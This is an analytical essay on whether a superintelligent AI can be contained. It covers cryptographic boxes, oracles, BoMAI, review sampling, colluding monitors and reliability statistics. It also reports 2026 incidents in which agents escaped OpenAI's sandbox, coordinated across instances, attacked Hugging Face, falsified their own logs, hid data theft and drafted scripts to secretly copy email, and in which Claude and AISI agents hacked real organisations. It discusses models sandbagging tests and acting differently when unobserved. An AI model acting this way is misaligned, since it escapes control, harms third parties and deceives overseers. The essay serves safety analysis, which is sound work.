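A one-time pad is a list of random numbers as long as the message. Alice shifts each letter along the alphabet by the next number on the list, and Bob, who has the same list, shifts it back. Suppose AIvan intercepts four scrambled letters. One list would turn them into STAY and another into OPEN. Every list is equally likely, so the letters contain no information about which word Alice sent, and greater intelligence wouldn't help AIvan work it out.

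This guarantee depends on keeping the list secret, making it truly random and using it only once. Soviet agencies reused pages of their one-time pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read some of the messages. Even *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, which proposes using this kind of mathematics to contain a superintelligence, acknowledges that one-time pads failed unexpectedly during the Second World War. AIvan could also get around the encryption by persuading Bob to read the message aloud.

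Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion may fail and may expose the AI, and that a setup can require several people to act together. One way to require this is a *shared secret*. Suppose the key that opens a setup is the number 7, and that all arithmetic wraps round at 11, as a clock's wraps round at 12. The designers pick another number at random, such as 4, and compute 7 + 4x for x = 1, 2 and 3, which gives 0, 4 and 8. They give each of three officers one value of x and its result, which together form a point on a line. Any two officers can work out the key, because their two points determine the line. An AI that has completely won over one officer still learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key some line passes through that officer's point.

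The AI can still try to persuade a second officer. If it has a 10% chance of persuading any one person and must persuade three who decide independently, its chance of success is 1 in 1,000. If the same argument would work on all three, the AI's chance stays close to 10%. The AI-box games don't show which case is more realistic, because nobody seems to have reported a game with a committee.

Several of the safeguards cited in support of RAND's position have already failed against human attackers. The Stuxnet worm reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. A shielded room is no use once someone carries a phone into it. Critics add that repeated security reviews could take years, and that AI might improve too quickly to leave time for them. They also say companies and governments may never make the effort. A superintelligence might also exploit science that people haven't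 discovered.

Despite these objections, the one-time pad and the shared secret are two obstacles that intelligence doesn't get past, which is enough to refute the idea that it gets past any obstacle. But the objections do show that an obstacle like these blocks only one route, and that an AI would take another. For the hypothesis to hold, somebody would have to design a whole setup in which every route meets such a limit or at least a strong barrier. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* still asks what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

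The RAND work is mainly about protecting targets such as power grids from a hostile AI that is already outside, while containment restricts the AI itself. Protecting targets would help against an AI that criminals run on their own computers, which no laboratory's sandbox can do, but it means securing weapons, water supplies, factories and vehicles all over the world rather than one site. The Alice and Bob example doesn't apply directly to containment, because a contained AI would be trying to send its own message out, and other people's encryption won't stop that. Unguessable keys would still help, because an AI that can't compute the release key can't unlock its container by itself.

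### Whether people could do the restricting

Even if the barriers are good, an AI that does useful work through a wide channel, such as writing software, needs somebody to watch what it does and block any step towards escape. Careful review can catch plans that people couldn't have thought of but would recognise as dangerous, and a superintelligence might have some of these. It might also have plans that people couldn't recognise as dangerous until too late, and no amount of human attention would be enough to catch those.

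Review is also slow and expensive. If people check one action in every thousand, chosen at random, and an escape takes five actions, there is a 99.5% chance (0.999^5) that nobody checks any of them. If the escape takes a thousand actions, there is about a 63% chance that reviewers check at least one, but that may not help if the AI takes them all in a minute and the reviewers read their sample the next morning.

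The natural remedy is to have other AI systems monitor the smarter one. But only a superintelligence may be able to reliably restrict another superintelligence's options. Containment would then depend on the monitors, which might deliberately approve a dangerous action. Several superintelligences that cooperated could escape together even if each could stop any of the others. Adding more superintelligences helps only if they don't collude, which depends partly on their goals, and so on alignment.

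Nobody has shown that only a superintelligence could contain another superintelligence. The claim is most plausible for an AI that acts freely in a complicated environment, and least plausible where a power timer or a list of legal moves is enough to contain it. For systems at or slightly above human level, people helped by weaker AIs might spot most of the escape routes. A laboratory that started with such systems would still have to decide when one had become too capable for its reviewers, and the system might deliberately do badly on tests of its capability.

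## How much usefulness a contained system can keep

A sealed computer whose output nobody reads is very secure but worthless. An AI agent with open internet access and permission to run its own code can do a lot of work, but hardly anything contains it. The useful-setup claim, that a sufficiently capable AI will escape from any setup worth having, concerns setups between these two extremes. Assessing it requires knowing which combinations of security and usefulness people can achieve.

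A system can sometimes be made more secure without becoming less useful. If a museum uses a language model to translate old letters, disconnecting the model from the internet makes it safer without making the translations worse. A restriction reduces usefulness little when it removes something the job doesn't need. Operators have to choose between security and usefulness only after they have made all the security improvements that leave the system as useful as before.

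A contained system's usefulness depends on the task as well as on how much the system may output. Suppose a drug company has 1,024 candidate molecules, only one of which works, and each costs £1 million to test. Testing them in random order would cost more than £500 million on average. An AI that reliably identifies the right molecule saves almost all of that with a ten-bit answer. But ten bits would be useless to a company that wants its AI to write software.

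### Oracles

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concludes that an oracle, which can only answer questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle can explain a disease, compare two bridge designs or predict a harvest. It is badly suited to work that needs many quick actions, such as balancing a power grid second by second. Staff could carry out its instructions as they arrived, but if they followed them without thinking, the oracle would in effect be running the grid.

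The basic design depends on people noticing bad answers, but Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that they won't. In their model, the oracle gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, perhaps through bribery, blackmail or some distant side effect. A sufficiently intelligent oracle would give that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two ways to prevent this.

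The *low-bandwidth oracle* has to choose from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe. The 2^k formula in the section on leaks bounds the danger of such a list. The designers also have to decide how to reward the choice. If the oracle is asked which of 101 companies' shares will do best next week, it might earn 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst, and 0.91 for the tenth best.

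But people hear the answer before the week is over. If investors rush to buy the shares that the oracle names, the price rises, so the oracle may do best by naming the company whose price it can raise the most. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. Asking which of ten paintings is a forgery meets this condition, but asking which of ten banks will fail first may not.

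A low-bandwidth oracle can also help with questions that have no obvious right answer, such as which research project to fund. The operators fund the project it recommends and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if that judgement is subjective. This requires funding a second project each time, and people have to come up with the projects themselves because the oracle can only choose from a list.

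The *counterfactual oracle* may give much longer answers. It works like this:

1. The operators ask for something measurable, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers.
2. Usually, perhaps 99 times in 100, they shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.
3. In the remaining cases, which happen at random, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

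The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the true figure, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)². With that score, the oracle does best by giving the average figure it expects if nobody sees the answer. For example, if the profit is equally likely to be £10 million or £20 million, answering 15 brings an average penalty of 25, while answering 10 brings one of 50.

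Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed amount. When people saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. So if a company would have earned 6 and the network publicly predicted 6, the company earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. A network that learned from public predictions could have predicted 10.5 for this company and been exactly right, but only because its prediction would have raised the profit to 10.5 (70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5).

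A prediction of what would happen if nobody read it is useful for some questions but not others. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can use to prevent the predicted outcome. A health ministry can use a forecast of how many people would catch a disease if nobody acted on the forecast, but an investor who wants to know a share price after the forecast becomes public can't use this kind of prediction.

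There are other limits on what operators can ask. The automatic system has to find out the truth without help from the answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is worth asking only if somebody will test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. The design can't readily reward an oracle for inventing a treatment, because people can't make and test an invention they haven't seen, and a machine would have to do it instead. Operators also mustn't respond to a hidden answer by putting the same question to another oracle, because the original oracle might then predict a world in which people had read the replacement's answer.

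*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the system plans using an imaginary world where no one reads its answers. The operators can still read every real answer.

A list of safe answers restrains an oracle whatever its goals are, but the counterfactual reward works only if the oracle wants that reward and nothing else. In this respect the counterfactual design is closer to alignment than to containment. Training a neural network with a reward doesn't guarantee that it will want only the reward, because it may learn to pursue something else that accompanied the reward during training. An oracle like that could still use its long answers to manipulate people.

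### BoMAI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a physical barrier with a deliberately short-sighted goal. Their system, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a *reinforcement learner*, a program that learns to choose whatever actions bring it the most reward. A very capable program of this kind would ordinarily have a reason to seize control of the source of its rewards and stop people from taking it back. BoMAI's setup is meant to make this pointless:

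1. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
2. It tries to maximise only its total reward for the current *episode*, which is a session with a time limit.
3. No information can leave the room until the operator opens the door. Opening it ends the episode, and any steps that remain earn nothing.
4. So by the time BoMAI's words can affect the outside world, it already has every reward that it cares about.

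The room has to stop both the operator and the computer from signalling to the outside. Cohen and colleagues propose putting the operator in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between each layer and a metal cage around the whole. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy everything, including the operator. The hardest path to block is sound through the solid support under the glass box. They sketch a way to cancel this sound but don't claim to have solved the engineering. They think a large company could afford such a room.

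Even a perfect room doesn't guarantee that BoMAI will ignore the outside world, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work and might get this wrong. For instance, it might suspect that its real reward is the number left in the computer's memory, which somebody could change later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits BoMAI's past experience as well as the truth does. BoMAI might then try to trick the operator into having the number changed after the door opens.

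Cohen and colleagues discourage such theories by making BoMAI favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen while the door is shut, and a BoMAI that relies on such a model has no reason to interfere outside. A model that uses *ℓ* memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells reduce this weight about a thousandfold if β is 0.5 and ten billionfold if β is 0.1.

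Their safety theorem is about *benign* models, in which the rewards of an episode don't depend on anything outside that BoMAI's actions during the episode cause. As β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models, and never goes back, approaches 1. The result has several conditions:

- A correct model of the world is among those that BoMAI considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than a correct one.
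- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The room is as tight as the designers believe, since otherwise the harmful models may be the accurate ones.

The evidence for the memory condition is thin, and Cohen and colleagues call it preliminary. They looked at successful programs for ten simulated control tasks and found that larger tasks tended to need larger networks, from 8 units wide for a pendulum to 1,600 for a walking robot on difficult ground. The theorem depends on a more specific claim, that modelling the room and its surroundings takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

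A more serious limitation is that the theorem guarantees safety only "eventually", without specifying how many episodes BoMAI needs first. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. That is plausible, but they admit the argument is informal. The sealed room can't guarantee safety until then, because the operator leaves after each episode remembering what BoMAI wrote.

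Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with a vast number of alternatives. If its assumptions hold, it is evidence that high capability, free-text output and a lack of incentive to escape are logically compatible, but it doesn't establish that engineers can build such a system.

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes while it learns, and they expect it to do far better. Given enough data about cancer, it might propose research that no person would have thought of. But the operator has to score the proposal before the door opens, and therefore before anyone can test it on a patient. This gives BoMAI an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only where the operator could spot a mistake.

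"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" suggests using later episodes to ask for the best argument against a proposal, so that the operators become better judges. The paper doesn't treat deception as a dangerous failure, since people can keep adjusting the system until it works. That seems too relaxed if someone acts on a proposal before discovering its fault. A convincing but mistaken cancer treatment could kill patients even if BoMAI had no ambitions outside its room.

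The counterfactual oracle doesn't benefit from sounding convincing, because the facts determine its reward. However, people can ask it only about things that an automatic system can later measure.

### Running an AI under encryption

A computer gives off heat and radio waves even if nobody reads its screen, and a superintelligence might find a way to use them. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, suggests preventing this with *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it.

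Suppose Alice wants Bob to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. She adds a secret 50 to each and gives him 53 and 54. He returns 107, and she subtracts 100 to get 7. Real schemes hide the numbers far better, and *fully homomorphic* schemes allow any computation, including running an AI. The cryptographer Craig Gentry found the first fully homomorphic scheme shortly before Christiano wrote.

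For a question with a checkable answer, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's program and any data it needs, then run the program on a computer that doesn't have the secret key.
2. The AI produces an answer, which is also encrypted.
3. The operators destroy the AI.
4. The computer tests the encrypted answer automatically, and the operators decrypt only whether it passed.
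5. If it passed, they decrypt the answer. If it failed, they never see it.

Without the key, nobody can efficiently distinguish the encrypted run of a hostile AI from that of a harmless program. If the AI could make the computer's emissions detectably different, it would have broken the encryption. So the operators can let the AI study any amount of information about the world, including information about people, which Chalmers wanted to keep out of a leakproof simulation.

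This protection assumes that the encryption is sound and that the key stays secret. Christiano concedes that the equipment handling the key may leak it through radiation, and he suggests more elaborate cryptography to deal with that. The protection also assumes that the automatic test leaves the AI little room to do harm. If a question has only one correct answer, such as the prime factors of a large number, the AI can only supply or withhold it. If many answers would pass, the AI can influence people by choosing among them.

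Christiano's original, more ambitious aim was to have a hostile AI write a friendly one, along with whatever an automatic checker needed to certify it. A commenter thought it very unlikely that people would be able to verify a friendly AI from a hostile source before they could build one themselves. Christiano agrees that certification would probably be extremely hard, but he expects it to be easier than building a friendly AI from scratch. His method doesn't depend on this use, because it works for any problem whose solutions can be tested automatically.

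Containment still severely limits the AI's usefulness. The AI can't ask what a question means, try an experiment or fix an answer that failed. Encryption also makes computation much slower. Christiano called the encryption schemes of 2010 very inefficient and expected them to improve over years or decades. If encryption slowed each step by a factor of 100,000, a one-hour computation would take more than eleven years.

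### Three uses compared

How much these restrictions matter depends on what people want from the AI. The security claims below are the strongest that seem defensible if the setup works as designed.

| Use | Output people need | Strongest security claim |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | Scores, and usually logs that staff can study | The known ways out are closed for this model and this test, and alarms would probably reveal an attempt to escape or falsify results |
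| Answering questions whose answers can be checked | One answer that has passed an automatic test | Whatever the AI's goals, only an answer that passes gets out, and if only one can pass, the AI can't choose another |
| Open-ended research with tools | Code, experiments, long reports and repeated exchanges with people | An estimated chance of escape for a stated model and period, with no general guarantee against harmful output |

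Testing looks like the easiest of these to contain, since the lab wants information about the model, not its help. But *The AGI Containment Problem* lists requirements that go well beyond cutting off the internet. Researchers must be able to repeat a test exactly, which means recording every source of randomness. They must also restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards and keep simultaneous tests from communicating. The AGI must not be able to study its alarms closely. In 2016 no available software met all these requirements, though Babcock and colleagues thought people could build it by combining existing methods with a few new parts.

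Testing an untrusted AGI may be dangerous, so Babcock and colleagues would stop two-way conversation with it above some level of intelligence and, at a higher level, handle even its logs with great care. A lab could begin by releasing a few scores and add more detail as it learned more. But some abilities are hard to measure without tools and realistic surroundings. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped in July 2026, and a test like that needs nearly as much containment as open-ended research.

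Much stronger claims are possible when an answer can be checked, but only about what the check covers. A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from its premises, but 500 trial runs of a program can't establish that it won't reveal a hidden fault on the 501st. People can sometimes split a larger job so that more of it can be checked. For example, an automatic system might check whether a bridge design can carry a given load, while engineers decide for themselves where to build it.

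Open-ended research is harder because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. A materials scientist might want an AI to order samples, run a furnace, study a failure and write new control software. The operators cannot approve a list of answers beforehand because nobody knows which questions will come up. They can still keep the AI in one laboratory and forbid certain chemicals, but their confidence then depends mostly on monitoring and on estimates of what the AI can do.

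### Competition and loosened limits

Even a design that preserves most of an AI's usefulness may impose a greater burden than the AI's owners will accept. Light and heavy containment differ in burden as well as strength. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes light methods as requiring little more from developers than adopting a piece of software, medium ones as noticeably reducing performance or slowing development, and heavy ones as severely hindering the work. Babcock and colleagues thought the methods then available for containing superintelligence were too burdensome for competitive AGI projects.

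A containment method that is burdensome to use can also become less secure, because people work around it. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers on a disconnected network may make unintended connections to get around technical problems. An engineer who needs an hour to bring in each software update by hand has a reason to plug in a network cable just once. A barrier that is easier to work with might be more secure if engineers don't bypass it.

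When laboratories compete, even a small slowdown from containment can eventually erase a lead. Suppose a laboratory is three months ahead of an otherwise equal rival, and containment slows it by a fifth. The rival gains a fifth of a month every month and catches up after fifteen months. If containment halves the laboratory's speed, the rival catches up after six months.

In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Kaj Sotala objects that containment assumes builders want to contain their AI. One careful group's success may be of limited benefit once another group builds an AI and deliberately frees it. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala gives reasons someone might do this, including profit, competitive pressure, terrorism and ethical beliefs. Owners might also put an AI in charge of a large company, which would give it money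 and staff without it having to escape.

The same pressure applies to oracles. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, expect owners to release them, since automating nearly every job will eventually make economic sense. A bank might begin by having analysts study each recommendation from an oracle. After a year of good results, the analysts might only skim them. The bank might then turn the oracle into an agent by connecting it directly to the trading system, without any single step looking reckless.

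This objection shows a limit of containment, though it concerns what people will do rather than what they can do. A laboratory that contains its AI prevents that AI from causing a disaster, but it can't protect the world from an equally dangerous AI that somebody else has released.

A short period of safe use may be enough. Babcock and colleagues want containment to last only until researchers have developed safer AGIs, and Christiano's original scheme needs to succeed only once. A contained AI could also produce things that would stay useful even if its owners later shut it down, such as a proof or a vaccine that people had tested in the ordinary way.

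The reply works only if the period is long enough to produce something people can check, and if others then use it. A safer kind of AGI that was as cheap and capable as the dangerous kind might spread quickly. If it ran at half the speed, rivals would have the same reason to reject it as they had to reject containment. The original laboratory would also have to keep its limits in place until the work was done. Destroying the AI before reading its answer, as Christiano proposes, would stop the owners from giving that copy more freedom, but they could still build another.

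## From possible to likely: estimating whether containment will hold

Suppose a mathematician proves that some setup could hold a particular AGI for a year while it does useful work. A lab that wants to switch on this AGI still doesn't know whether its own setup will hold. Someone has to find a good enough design in time, build it correctly and use it as intended, and even then a flaw might remain. The percentages below are made up, and each assumes that everything in the rows above it has gone well.

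| Condition | Chance | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A good enough design exists | 100% | Nothing, given the proof |
| People find it in time | 60% | The AGI is ready before the design is |
| They build it correctly | 70% | A contractor misconfigures a firewall |
| They use it as intended | 50% | Staff turn off a monitor that slows them down |
| It holds | 90% | The AI finds a flaw that nobody knew about |

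Multiplying the five gives 0.189, so containment in this example is possible but has only a 19% chance of success. The breakdown also helps identify where effort would matter most. Raising the last figure from 90% to 99% would increase the overall chance only to 21%, whereas raising the chance of proper use from 50% to 90% would increase it to 34%.

A long list of conditions can make almost any plan look hopeless, especially if people forget that the conditions are related. A lab that allows enough time to find a good design will probably also build it with care, and the 70% should reflect that. Multiplying the probabilities also leaves out cases where a bad setup holds because the AI never tries to get out, so the chance that nothing escapes is somewhat higher than 19%.

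Nobody can measure these figures precisely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to work with experts' imprecise and disputed estimates. The incidents of 2026 now provide some evidence about the last three conditions.

### The incidents of 2026

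The best-documented case is the July escape from OpenAI's sandbox. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers as early accounts suggested.

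OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several causes:

- OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined previously unknown flaws in a service inside it.
- The company's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI thinks its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
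- Training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible.
- One team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the warning signs didn't lead to an adequate response.

In early July, OpenAI responded to a related security incident by rebuilding the faulty service, and then resumed the evaluations. Its timeline lists the rebuilding and the agents' return to the internet on the same day. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the company began stopping the evaluations on 19 July.

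Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the test machines had internet access, although the instructions told the models otherwise. Anthropic considers this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (a *harness* is the software that connects a model to its task). One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but an older one realised this and carried on. In October, Newsbomb's *Anthropic* reported that, according to the documents for the company's stock market listing, four models were involved. The documents again gave the misconfiguration as the cause.

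The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that a software maintainer targeted by one agent rejected its code, and that AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the possible contributing factors AISI named include disabled safeguards, a failure to tell the agents explicitly what they mustn't do, and internet access that the testers had provided deliberately. Because the agents had been given that access, their actions were attempts at harmful output, not escapes.

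More disclosures followed in the autumn:

- On 15 October, OpenAI published details of four incidents from June. In one, according to Centrum.cz's *AI od OpenAI získala 147 tisíc řádků neveřejných dat a obešla zabezpečení*, a model looking for answers to five questions downloaded 147,451 rows of a research organisation's private data, concealed what it had done, and got the questions wrong anyway.
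- Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes Anthropic's own review of the AISI test, which it published on 23 October. The company found it very difficult to turn its model away from the attack, even by telling it that it was dealing with real developers.
- On 18 November, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them.

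None of this proves that containment is impossible, because nobody had closed the path out in Anthropic's three cases, and nobody had meant to close it in AISI's. These were failures to build a setup correctly or to use it carefully enough. They happened at organisations with far more expertise than most, so they are a good reason to lower the 70% and the 50% in the table above.

OpenAI's case gives pessimists more support because a barrier the company had tested failed due to flaws it didn't know about. But the case involved only one sandbox, which had a complicated service inside it and its monitors turned off. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is a plausible forecast of how difficult containment will be.

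METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned fixes or whether they will work. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these would examine whether a developer's countermeasures address the root causes.

The incidents also can't provide a general failure rate. Labs can only disclose the failures they find, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. Most labs also don't publish how many runs pass without trouble.

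### Small risks over many uses

Just as a 1 in 1,000 risk each fortnight grows to about 93% over a century, a small risk per use grows with the number of uses. If each use has a chance *p* of failure, independent of the others, then:

P(at least one failure in *n* uses) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 63%. A million uses produce one failure on average, but some series of a million would contain two or three failures and others none, which is why the chance is below 100%.

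METR reports that the experiments OpenAI started on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. A lab that launched 20,000 agents a day would reach a million in fifty days. To keep the chance of even one containment failure over that period to 1%, it would need a failure rate of about one in 100 million per agent.

Other industries set targets of this kind. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical equipment in civil aircraft. Even that rate gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

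The formula assumes that failures are independent, but Anthropic's weren't. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but four of the six used the same fictional scenario and reached the same real company. A misconfigured environment puts every run inside it at risk, while runs in a sound environment may have almost no risk. For a given average rate, this clustering makes it less likely that a lab will have any failures, but more likely that a lab with one failure will have several. Counting environments may therefore be more informative than counting runs.

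### What a clean test record supports

A lab could try to show through testing that containment rarely fails. If each trial independently has a probability *p* of failure, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A higher failure rate would make that result even less likely, so after *n* trials without a failure, the lab can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand such trials support a limit of 0.3%, and supporting a limit of one in a million takes about three million.

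Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty in terms of running time. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing. On their analysis, the observer should think it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, about 114,000 years.

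Finding and fixing faults helps, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are usually fixed first. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which makes a clean record from before the repair weaker evidence. And fixing a known way out may leave others open, as when agents got past OpenAI's rebuilt service almost immediately.

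A lab might instead point to its record with earlier containment projects. If all *n* projects succeeded, and the lab knew nothing else about its chances, it should expect the next to succeed with a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure would still be 1/12, or about 8%. Littlewood and Strigini think such calculations are probably too optimistic, because they treat the new project as similar to the old ones. An AGI lab's earlier successes would have been with weaker AI systems.

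All these calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. Engineers testing ordinary software can try to choose cases that match what customers will do. But Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that AI models may behave differently in test environments. Suppose an AI tries to escape only when it believes that nobody is testing it. Three million trials without an escape attempt would then be almost no evidence of what it would do after testing.

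Such an AI would have to recognise a test, and present models sometimes can't. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock gave the year as 2026. Testers could exploit this confusion for now, but relying on it with a superintelligence would be risky.

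A better approach is to test the barrier separately by having skilled attackers, human or AI, try as hard as they can to break out. Their behaviour then doesn't depend on whether they think it's a test. If they fail, this only shows that the barrier resists attackers of their ability, and a more capable AI might find a flaw they missed.

The lab also has to recognise a failure when it happens. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched how to tamper with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and observed that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible. They added that once the number of tests is no longer the main problem, people have to worry more about whether the testing equipment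 is trustworthy.

They also denied having set any universal limit on what engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, and some nuclear protection systems could in principle need only a few lines of code. The limit also varies between containment barriers, and for some components a proof like seL4's can provide more confidence than any feasible amount of testing.

### When the safety argument itself is wrong

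Suppose a lab's experts calculate that an AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. The experts have really calculated the chance of escape *if their argument is sound*. With X for the escape and A for a sound argument, the overall chance is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

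If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 10% chance of escape if it is, the second term is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The first term is about one in a billion. The overall risk is therefore about a million times what the experts calculated, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake, so making the calculation more precise wouldn't help.

An error rate of 1% may not be too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum because retraction catches only some serious errors. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. Neither figure comes from AI security, but a team claiming a much lower error rate should have some evidence for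 it.

They divide the possible mistakes into three kinds, which suit containment well:

- The *theory* may be wrong. An AI might exploit physics that nobody has discovered.
- The *model*, which applies the theory to a particular case, may leave something out. The mathematics of one-time pads is sound, but anyone who assumed that Soviet agencies never reused a page would have overestimated their security.
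- The *calculation* may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument should raise a calculated risk of one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher. This is their reply to the objection that the doubt could just as easily mean the risk is lower. Their correction makes little difference to a moderate estimate, such as a 10% chance of escape, and it lowers estimates close to 100%. If someone claims to have proved that an AI will certainly escape, but there is a 20% chance that the proof is wrong or irrelevant and a 50% chance of escape in that case, the overall chance of escape is 90%.

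A second, independent argument can help answer another objection, that no one can establish a low risk because every argument might be wrong. If each argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000. If the AGI would then have a 10% chance of escaping, this case adds one in 100,000 to the total risk. The calculation requires the arguments to be independent. Two proofs about different programs may not be, because both may assume that the same memory chip works.

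### Barriers that fail together

Labs can also combine barriers so that one may hold where another fails. If three barriers each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time, so mediocre barriers might together make a secure setup.

If there is also a 5% chance of an event that defeats all three barriers at once, such as the theft of an administrator's password that controls them all, the chance of total failure becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly fifty times higher. Adding a fourth barrier controlled by the same password would reduce it only to about 5.0%. Halving the chance of the shared event instead would reduce it to about 2.6%.

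Engineers have studied this problem in *design diversity*, in which separate teams write different versions of the same program so that one version can cover for another's mistakes. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that this makes software more reliable than a single version. But in experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, the gain was much smaller than it would have been if the versions failed independently. Separate teams sometimes make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

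A capable AI can similarly cause several barriers to fail together. If one skill defeats all three barriers, the second and third add nothing, just as extra officers add nothing if the same argument would persuade them all. Barriers are more useful when each takes a different skill to defeat. For example, an AI that is good at finding software flaws may still have no way to influence a mechanical timer.

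People can create a common cause when they decide how to run a test. OpenAI ran its July evaluations with reduced safeguards to measure what its models could do, so the agents faced neither the monitors nor the protections that OpenAI applies to its public products. In a later experiment, the company found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic also ran its evaluations without its usual safeguards, assuming that the test environment was sealed.

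### Does every nonzero risk end in failure?

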